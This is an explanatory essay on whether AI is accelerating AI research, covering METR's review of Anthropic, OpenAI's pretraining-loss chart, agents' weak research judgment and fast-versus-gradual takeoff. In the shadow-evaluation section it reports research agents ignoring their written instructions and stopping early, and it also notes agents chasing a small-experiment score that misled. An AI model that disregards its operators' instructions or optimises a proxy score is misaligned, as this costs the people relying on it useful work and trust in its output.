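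Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic cancelled one planned part of the assessment midway, a check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

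Anthropic's own figures were similar. In a public report in August 2026, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. Whether the factor has reached two matters mostly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

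AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up for 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz.

### Faster progress at what?

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower conclusion applied to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a clear standard of success.

Benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks, which are also the easiest to train models on because the score determines which attempts are rewarded. Models could therefore improve at twice the old rate on these tasks while improving much more slowly at choosing a research question or noticing that a result makes no sense. METR called the link between benchmark results and broader abilities uncertain. It also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already solve most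 of the tasks and are therefore hard to tell apart.

METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". This finding may matter more to the dispute over AI's failures. If METR is right about both this and the acceleration, AI has already sped up AI research a good deal while remaining weak at some of the most important work. People at Anthropic made up for the weakness, so the finding doesn't show how far AI could go without them.

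### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text before any post-training. A model reads text in chunks called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. OpenAI's chart uses the label "log-perplexity", which AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) explains is the same quantity in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A lower loss means better predictions. A probability of one in two gives a loss of 0.69, and one in ten gives 2.30.

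In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that this number is the best guide to progress, because most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He hopes AI companies will use the number to set shared safety standards.

The record of pretraining loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own programs. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The researchers left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the calculation.

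This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. The earlier period is a misleading baseline, because OpenAI was then making most of its progress outside pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Models became far more capable in those years, but pretraining loss showed almost none of this improvement, because it came from better post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every 3.5 months from 2024 on, twice as fast as METR's original estimate.

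Nor does the chart reveal why loss began to fall faster. AI may have helped OpenAI's researchers find better methods, but there are several other possibilities:

- OpenAI may have used more computing power. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training compute instead of time. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5, so size alone had already produced some of the improvement. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not of OpenAI's.
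- The training data may have changed. The test consists entirely of code, so a model that reads more code in training could do better on it without improving as much at predicting other text.
- OpenAI switched to a different way of dividing text into tokens with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and progress before 2026 would look slower than it really was.
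- The set of test code is small, as OpenAI admits. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

Results on other kinds of text and figures from other companies would help separate these explanations. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

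The day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra used it to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the hidden evidence. She argues that AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast, for three reasons.

First, researchers contribute only part of the growth in capability, and the rest comes from using more computing power to train models. If only algorithmic progress sped up, it would have to become 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, assuming algorithms and computing power used to contribute equally. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, algorithmic progress would have to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, since the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

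Second, researchers need experiments to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress. That gives a range of 4 to 9. A different balance between labour and experiments would change the answer a great deal:

| Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with before | Labour needed if it counts for two-thirds | Labour needed if it counts for half | Labour needed if it counts for a third |
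|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.8-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 2.5 times | 4-fold | 6-fold | 16-fold |
| 3 times | 5-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold |

Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the uplift may have reached about 10, though it could be substantially more or less. She compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day outside the company. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way.

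Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. But the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI helped them. Kwa (2026) concluded only that coding agents by themselves gave an uplift of more than 2, based on the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code. That is compatible with an uplift of 10 but does little to support it. The lower estimate of acceleration would also require a much smaller uplift. If progress were 1.4 times as fast, and algorithms and computing power had contributed equally before, algorithmic progress would be 1.8 times as fast. By Cotra's method, that would require a 3.2-fold gain in labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

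A large uplift would also be evidence about how tightly computing power limits research. In the standard formula, if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0.5, no amount of extra labour could triple research effort on the same computing power. At 0.8, it would take about 14 times as much labour. So if AI's help with thinking and coding has tripled the rate of algorithmic progress, computing power can't be as tight a limit as some economists feared, unless AI has also helped researchers learn more from each experiment.

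### Does the acceleration compound?

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. She thinks it's reasonable to expect better models to speed researchers up even more, which would bring the next models sooner.

A date this close can follow from simple arithmetic. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of former progress takes six months. If that much progress doubled the pace again, the next year's worth would take three months and the one after that six weeks. Continued without end, the series would take one year in total. But the result depends heavily on how much progress each doubling takes. If each doubling took two years' worth, the series would last two years. If each took three times as much progress as the one before, the acceleration would die out, as in one version of Eth and Davidson's toy model.

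Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration also gives reason for doubt. If experiments count for half of research effort, even a tenfold uplift raises total effort only about 3.2-fold. Over the 16 points on the Epoch index that they used for their estimate, that averages about 7.5% per point, half the 15% they calculated is needed. Under the most favourable growth rate for algorithms that they considered, only 7% is needed, so 7.5% would be just enough. The latest models could also have produced a much larger gain than this average.

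The acceleration might instead be a one-time gain. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over about a year, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising, holding steady or falling by October 2026. The confidence interval is wide enough to allow all three.

A similar acceleration occurred in April 2024, when growth in the best score on the Epoch index sped up by 90%, according to Epoch AI. This was around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts). Progress on most of the other measures Epoch AI examined also sped up. The exception was a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because developers had not trained them for such conditions. Growth did not keep accelerating at that rate. METR could treat March 2024 to October 2025 as a single baseline period for Anthropic,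 even though it began at about the time of the jump.

A new training method can produce a jump of this kind because companies start by using very little compute on it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips. Once reinforcement learning uses half, the company can only double it, and after that it can grow no faster than the company's total compute.

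Help from AI has no such built-in ceiling, since each better model can increase it. But because new ideas get harder to find, as Cotra points out, a fixed amount of help would not keep progress at double the old pace for long. If AI tripled researchers' output once and then stopped improving, progress would speed up and then slow towards its former rate as the easy ideas ran out. If the pace stayed doubled for another year or two without faster growth in computing power or staff, that would suggest AI was becoming steadily more useful to researchers. How long that can continue depends a great deal on whether AI learns to do the parts of model training that METR found it could not yet handle alone.

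## Which research skills AI still lacks, and whether they are essential

METR's assessment of Anthropic does not settle which research skills AI still lacks. Several 2026 tests of particular kinds of research work give very different impressions of how good AI's judgment is.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measures how well coding agents do the jobs that the company's researchers hand to them. The main results appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

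| Kind of task | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August 1 to October 18 |
| Writing code that runs finished models and serves them to users | 25%, August 1 to October 18 |

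A task counted as a success only if the agent finished it without human intervention. The rise since March may not come entirely from better agents. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over those months, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

A change in which tasks researchers delegate could greatly raise the success rate even if the agents don't improve. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones. If a fifth of the delegated tasks are clearly specified, the overall success rate is 22%. If three-fifths are, it is 46%. Researchers who have come to trust their agents may also give them harder work, which would lower the rate. Running the March agents on October's tasks would show whether the agents had improved or researchers had only delegated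 different tasks.

The unaided rate is also a poor measure of how much time the agents save. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI report, from September, in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs an hour of help with an eight-hour job still saves its user about seven hours. The unaided rate therefore understates the benefit to today's researchers, but it is the more relevant figure for a loop that has to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people.

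The September report's charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, according to The Rundown AI. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and the other 40 are uncertain, such a chart would show a 50% success rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

Agents' success rates don't divide neatly between engineering and work that takes judgment. Working alone, agents finished only a quarter of the tasks involving code that serves models, which is engineering. They finished 79% of the tasks that involved watching a training run, which takes some judgment about which odd readings matter. The comparison is rough because the tasks may differ in difficulty. Still, a low success rate is less of a problem in serving code than in most research, because a company can measure how fast a program runs and whether the model's answers have changed.

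OpenAI also interviewed and surveyed its researchers. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". Yet the median respondent in the 101-person survey would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the agents would have to make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive for that trade to break even.

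### METR's tests of judgment

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that in a typical session people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. This shows how people use AI, not whether AI could do the planning, since people may keep that work for themselves out of habit or because they enjoy it. Finding out whether AI could do it would require letting it try.

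METR did this on a small scale in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Its tests included the one in which METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

Designing evaluations is part of AI research, because a company that can't measure what its new model can do can't tell whether a change to the training method helped. A good evaluation has to measure something that matters, be hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, and leave no easy way to cheat. No automatic score covers all of this, so METR's staff had to judge the designs themselves. Most first ideas for an evaluation are probably poor, whoever has them, so it's hard to judge how bad a result of zero is without knowing how many designs by people the same staff would have found useful.

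The philosophy task allows a clearer comparison with humans but is less relevant to AI research. No experiment can show that a philosophical argument is good, so a grader has to notice the gaps in its reasoning. Researchers need a similar skill to judge whether a proposal makes sense before spending money on it. But they can also learn from earlier experiments, and a model might do that well even if it judges philosophy poorly.

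Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the shift to more creative evaluations and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He had recently helped run a much longer test of the same weakness.

### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The papers' own authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the answers as if reviewing them for a leading AI conference. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

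Ordinary peer review would have been a less reliable test. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the conference accepts. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

One paper was about how to describe and control the "personas", or characters, that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that no longer resemble what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and full web access. The agents received no hints about promising approaches.

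Both agents failed. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the other scored 1, a "Strong Reject". One grader, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical fault they met, including repeated crashes on four rented machines. They also started with sensible ideas. Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, and each paper contained minor findings that interested them.

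The agents interpreted their results poorly. They began with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the tests were negative. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few possible warning signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, the second of the graders, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

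The researchers' attempts to prevent some of these failures are a good test of whether patches work. Agents had also committed themselves too early in trial runs, so the researchers required them to explore for 48 hours before they started writing. Another AI agent could waive this rule if it considered the exploration sufficient. The rule didn't solve the problem, perhaps because it left the decision to a system with the same weakness.

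The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later found. But it listed the worst faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The earlier arithmetic about checkers assumed that a system that learns of an error redoes the step correctly, but these agents learned of the error and could not think of anything much better to do. The reviewer may also have been a poor judge. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

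Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. But the low scores probably don't come from a quirk of one model, because nearly all of the same failures appeared when the researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. Both of the tested models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues planned a larger round with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

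Before the runs, twelve of the researchers' collaborators, who study AI agents for a living, predicted what would happen. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept" was 30%. But nine of the eleven who described the failures they expected were wrong about which skill would fail. They thought the agents would get stuck in a loop of technical errors, which did not happen.

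### 129 wrong turns

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, gives a more favourable account of AI's judgment. It reports a test based on real sessions from January to March 2026, in which Anthropic researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The test uses 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

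Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because the test includes only moments when the researcher chose badly. Anthropic itself says the comparison isn't like-for-like. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If every decision were one of these two types, a model with success rates of 64% and 20% would beat researchers more than half of the time only if the researchers chose badly more than two-thirds of the time.

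The judge's knowledge of what happened next probably also inflates the 64%. It knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse one. At the strong moments, this knowledge puts the models at a disadvantage, because the judge could compare an untested idea with one that had worked.

The improvement between the two models is better evidence, because both were tested on the same moments. It is about 17 more wins out of 129, which suggests real progress but is too few to measure it precisely.

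The results of the shadow evaluations and Anthropic's test can be compatible, since the two measure different things. In Anthropic's test, a researcher had already chosen the problem and gathered some evidence, and the model had to suggest one next step. In the shadow evaluations, each decision built on the agent's own earlier ones, and nobody corrected it when it went wrong. The agents did correct small mistakes themselves, but both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. A model that is good at choosing the next step may still be unable to see that a project needs to start again.

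The standards differ too. Anthropic compared its models with good researchers at their weaker moments, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to match work that researchers had spent months developing.

A model like this could be valuable as an adviser long before it could replace the researcher. Suppose researchers choose badly at one decision in five, and a model has a better idea at 64% of those decisions and at 20% of the rest. The model then has a better idea at about 29% of all decisions, and researchers who can recognise better ideas would gain from its advice in those cases. If a company let the model make every decision, it would do no better than before at the other 71%, and often worse.

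### Whether quantity can replace judgment

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up its own development even if Claude never acquires good research judgment. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude now does this kind of work very well. In one regular test, models try to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of these gains depends on how inefficient the program was at the start.

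How far this argument goes depends on what each experiment costs. Suppose one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works, and preparing each one takes $2,000 of the researcher's time. An agent prepares an idea for $20, but only one in a hundred works. The average cost of finding an idea that works is then:

| Computing cost of each experiment | Cost per success for the researcher | Cost per success for the agent |
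|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20,100 | $3,000 |
| $200 | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| $10,000 | $120,000 | $1,002,000 |

With these invented numbers, the agent is cheaper than the researcher when an experiment costs less than $200, even though its judgment is much worse. At $10,000 per experiment, its bad choices make it more than eight times as expensive as the researcher. The agent could become useful on larger experiments without matching the researcher's judgment. If one in 50 of its ideas worked, the break-even point would rise to $475. The break-even point would be lower for a company short of chips, because each failed experiment also uses chips that could have run another one.

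The table also assumes that someone can tell which experiments succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an Anthropic experiment where this was easy. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to let a weaker model train a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap between the two models' abilities that the training recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The copies of Claude recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

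The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the way to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to the full-scale models that Anthropic uses in its products. The agents were very effective at finding high scores in the small experiment, but those scores were a poor guide to what the company wanted. Someone had to doubt the score and run a different test to discover this, because more experiments of the same kind would not have revealed it.

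The shadow evaluations raise another problem for the argument from quantity. The agents could have run many more experiments, but they stopped early with most of their money unspent. Software can force an agent to continue, as METR's did in the NanoGPT contest, but the extra experiments would help only if the agent used them to question its conclusions. The agents in the shadow evaluations spent much of their effort confirming a negative finding.

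More AI output also requires more checking. In October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after finding a sign error and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reports. At Anthropic, human review of code has become a bottleneck, and employees working with AI produce far more ideas than the company can pursue. Claude now reviews every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs that escaped its earlier checks and caused past failures of Claude's website, but people or better tools would still have to find the rest.

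Anthropic argues that people could spend nearly all their time choosing directions, which it estimates is less than a tenth of the work. If that share stayed fixed, Amdahl's law implies that the limit on acceleration would be high. But the share might grow, because each extra experiment also takes some of a researcher's attention. It will stay small only if AI can also sort the results and show people the important ones, which requires some of the judgment that Anthropic assumes AI won't need.

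The two sides therefore disagree largely about how much AI progress comes from steadily improving a clear score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research. OpenAI's interviews offer a hint. Researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that came up in the interviews, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Codex could have done this without judging which insights deserved a large experiment. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

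### Learning from experience

A similar dispute concerns what AI systems learn after training. Developers normally stop adjusting a model's weights when training ends. An agent can still use available information, including instructions, files and its own notes, but doing a job doesn't change the underlying model. A person who wastes a month on a bad idea usually comes back with better judgment, while the next copy of the agent may repeat the mistake.

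Those who consider this a serious obstacle argue that research judgment comes from years of such experience, much of which nobody can write down. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions gives them some support, because it found that Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject. But expertise may only help people write clearer instructions, in which case better notes might supply much of what Claude lacks.

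Notes have not always been enough, because agents sometimes fail to act on them. The agents in the shadow evaluations could keep a running log of their research, and they had written instructions about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how many pages to write. They ignored all three instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so the conference would have rejected them unread.

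Some people think AI research can accelerate even if individual agents don't retain what they learn, because a company can record every experiment and train its next model on the useful ones. Every copy of that model then starts with those lessons, whereas each human researcher has to learn them individually. If the company trains a new model every six months, a lesson takes three months on average to reach the agents. That delay would slow the feedback loop but not necessarily stop it.

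This works only if the company can tell which lessons are correct. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success takes a long time to confirm, as Newsroom America notes about choosing a research direction. If a research direction takes six months to test, each test yields only one lesson, and that lesson may be wrong because a good direction can fail through bad luck or poor execution.

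AI companies do have one growing source of examples. Sessions like the ones in Anthropic's test record what a researcher tried and how it turned out, so a company could use them to train models to avoid similar detours. But most of the decisions in those sessions were about what to try next within a few hours of work, so a model would learn much less from them about which problems are worth a year.

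## Whether the remaining failures will disappear gradually or suddenly

Training models on records of past mistakes would probably remove their weaknesses gradually, over several generations, but the pace of research might change more abruptly. If one weakness limits everything else a system can do, nobody can see how much the system could do without that weakness until it is gone.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise the possibility of a sudden change in their discussion of hallucination on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*. Building a moon rocket takes long chains of thinking with very few errors, they write, so systems that make things up will struggle to produce major breakthroughs. Unreliability could hold AI back for years, or reliability could be the last missing piece, in which case AI would cross a critical threshold as soon as someone found a fix. They don't claim to know which is true,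 or whether the fix would be a clever trick or an idea as disruptive as the Transformer.

The money at stake doesn't settle the question either. A reliable model would be very profitable, so many people are working on the problem and may solve it soon. But they have been working on it for years, which may mean that it is unusually hard to solve. Yudkowsky and Soares say the answer matters little to their argument, because they expect someone to build more reliable AI eventually. But it matters a lot for the timing of an intelligence explosion, because a failure that lasts ten more years leaves far more time to prepare than one that lasts ten more months.

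### The record of overcome obstacles

In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI researchers are good at overcoming obstacles. Their three main examples differ in how much a new idea contributed. Claude's long struggle with the video game Pokémon Red is a useful fourth example.

| Obstacle | Year overcome | New idea | Other changes |
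|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | 2012 | Several refinements to a type of network from the 1980s | Faster chips and many more labelled images |
| Beating a Go champion | 2016 | Combining neural networks with a search through possible moves | Large amounts of computing power |
| Writing coherent text | 2020 | The Transformer, from 2017 | A model over 100 times the size of its predecessor |
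| Finishing Pokémon Red | 2026 | No single idea that outsiders know of | Better vision, memory and planning, and some new tools |

In Go, success came soon after the new idea, but in image recognition the basic idea was more than 20 years old before chips and data made it work so well. A long wait therefore doesn't show that researchers lack the key idea. They may already have it and need more computing power, which usually grows at a fairly predictable rate.

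The three successes can't show how long a typical obstacle lasts, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose obstacles that researchers had already overcome. They add that the field had more than 20 times as much private investment in 2025 as in 2012, and six times as many research teams. That growth should help, but the remaining obstacles have survived more effort than the earlier ones did.

Some predicted fixes have come late. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, predicted in 2023 that developers would largely eliminate hallucinations by 2025. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), forecasters on the website Metaculus were also too optimistic in 2025 about when Claude would finish Pokémon. Their 2026 forecasts were much better. From February, they mostly expected Claude to finish in May or June, and it finished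 in May.

### Hallucination and long games since 2025

Hallucination has become less common without any obvious breakthrough. On the hard questions from Artificial Analysis, the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones in November 2025, and more than six right answers for every wrong one a year later. Much of this gain probably came from broader knowledge, since Claude Fable 5.2 still often guesses when it lacks the answer.

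Models also make occasional mistakes on easy questions. The best model scores 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of such questions a model gets right every time (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). This standard is strict, but even rare mistakes on easy steps can ruin a long research project if nobody catches them.

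Yudkowsky and Soares used Pokémon as an example of the tasks needing long-term memory and consistent planning that were still hard for AI in July 2025. An Anthropic employee had started livestreaming Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red early that year. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), it played worse than a six-year-old would. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the very similar Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but with a lot of help from its harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

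Claude got better at Pokémon with each version. Opus 4.5 spent more than 50,000 steps in one office building, mainly because it ignored a key lying on the floor. It took roughly 200,000 steps to reach Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game, and got stuck there. Opus 4.6 reached the cave in about 30,000 steps, a huge improvement, but then spent months in it and did not finish the game. Opus 4.7 got through and finished, although *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* would not call that model a big leap in intelligence.

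The LessWrong account attributes Opus 4.7's success in the cave to better vision. A player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor to get through, and Opus 4.7 could see the switches. A commenter replied that Opus 4.6 could see them too but often dismissed them as decoration. Opus 4.6 once wrote a note about what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. Opus 4.7 also had some help, because it could save screenshots and press more buttons in a single step, and some luck, because it had thrown away an item that earlier versions had used to leave caves, losing their progress. *On getting unstuck* (2026) finds no clear moment of breakthrough, only steady improvement in several skills until Claude was just good enough.

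Newer models need less help. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 finished another Pokémon game, FireRed, using only screenshots, and that keeping notes in files improved its performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reported that the model's run through the puzzle game cost $571.

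These successes don't show that developers have solved planning and memory. The internet is full of Pokémon guides, and qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, attributes half of Fable 5's success at FireRed to memorised walkthroughs. Fable 5 wrote down the name of one item 141 turns before the game showed it. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran on Opus 4.8, a newer model than the one that finished Pokémon Red, yet they gave up on their best ideas early and ignored their own written instructions.

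### How a small repair can have a large effect

In Victory Road, a modest improvement made the difference between never finishing and finishing. Something similar could happen to the pace of research. Suppose AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed. Amdahl's law then gives these results:

| Share of research that AI does | Overall speed-up | Time for a project that used to take ten years |
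|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 | 25 months |
| 90% | 9.2 | 13 months |
| 99% | 50 | 2.4 months |
| 100% | 100 | 1.2 months |

Raising AI's share from 80% to 90% nearly doubles the speed of research, but raising it from 90% to 100% multiplies the speed by 11. If the share rose by one percentage point every month, going from 90% to 100% would take ten months, and more than half of the gain in speed would come in the last month.

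The calculation measures each task by how long it used to take people. It assumes that the steps happen one after another, that researchers can't skip the steps people still do, and that AI is as fast at the last tasks it learns as at all the others. This last assumption is doubtful, because AI may need many attempts at tasks it has only just learned. If it did the final tenth of the work only twice as fast as people, full automation would make research 17 times as fast, not 100. Waiting for experiments would have a similar effect. If half of the final tenth was spent waiting for chips to finish calculations, automating the other half would also make research only 17 times as fast.

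The size of the jump also depends on whether people can change jobs. In a company of 100 researchers, ten might do the work that AI can't. If the other 90 can join them, that work goes ten times as fast, which is roughly what the table assumes, and the final jump is smaller because some of the speed-up has already happened. If only those ten have the necessary judgment, research would run no faster than before, however quickly the agents worked, until the ten researchers' tasks were automated. It could then jump straight to 100 times its old speed.

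AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a related argument for a sudden jump. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough for every situation, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when the cars become common. Likewise, the first AI that can replace people at a wide range of jobs may be far better than people at many of the skills those jobs require.

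AI Impacts, a research group, is not convinced, because the same thing should happen whenever one technology replaces another, yet it had verified only about five cases in history where a single advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress. New technology can usually work alongside people before it replaces them, as AI already does in research. That makes a single leap less likely, but in the table people and AI work together until the end, and the speed still rises steeply. How sudden this would feel depends on how long the last few percentage points take, and few people would call it a jump if they took ten years.

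### Yudkowsky's last gear and Christiano's gradual climb

The idea of a last missing piece is older than today's language models. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that an AI improving its own design would probably either run out of improvements or improve explosively, because steady progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He also noted that chimpanzees share most of our DNA, yet people can do vastly more. He took this as slight evidence that general intelligence has a critical threshold, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

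Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected weaker AI systems to transform research and the economy before anyone built an extremely powerful one, because someone can usually build a slightly worse system a little earlier and companies have a strong incentive to do so. He thought AI that could raise economic growth to 50% a year would probably arrive years before AI that could raise it to 100%.

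Christiano also thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading. Evolution had not selected chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology or pass on knowledge, so fairly simple changes could have made them much better at both. Developers try to make AI useful at every stage, which leaves fewer easy gains of this kind for later.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected extremely fast progress once AI matched people at all the relevant skills. They disagreed mainly about how much would change before then.

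Events since then support Christiano's account of the early stages, at least within AI companies. METR thinks AI has probably sped up Anthropic's progress considerably, although AI can't yet do some of the most important parts of model training alone. So weaker systems have changed AI research before any system has surpassed people at all of it. The wider economy has changed much less than Christiano's account would suggest for the years before human-level AI, and growth has been far below 50%.

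None of this rules out a threshold further ahead. If research had sped up from two to nine times its old pace, an observer might reasonably expect it to reach ten times next, not knowing that fixing one more failure could take it to 100. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves left open whether AI needed another major insight or would "quietly cross some threshold" with existing methods.

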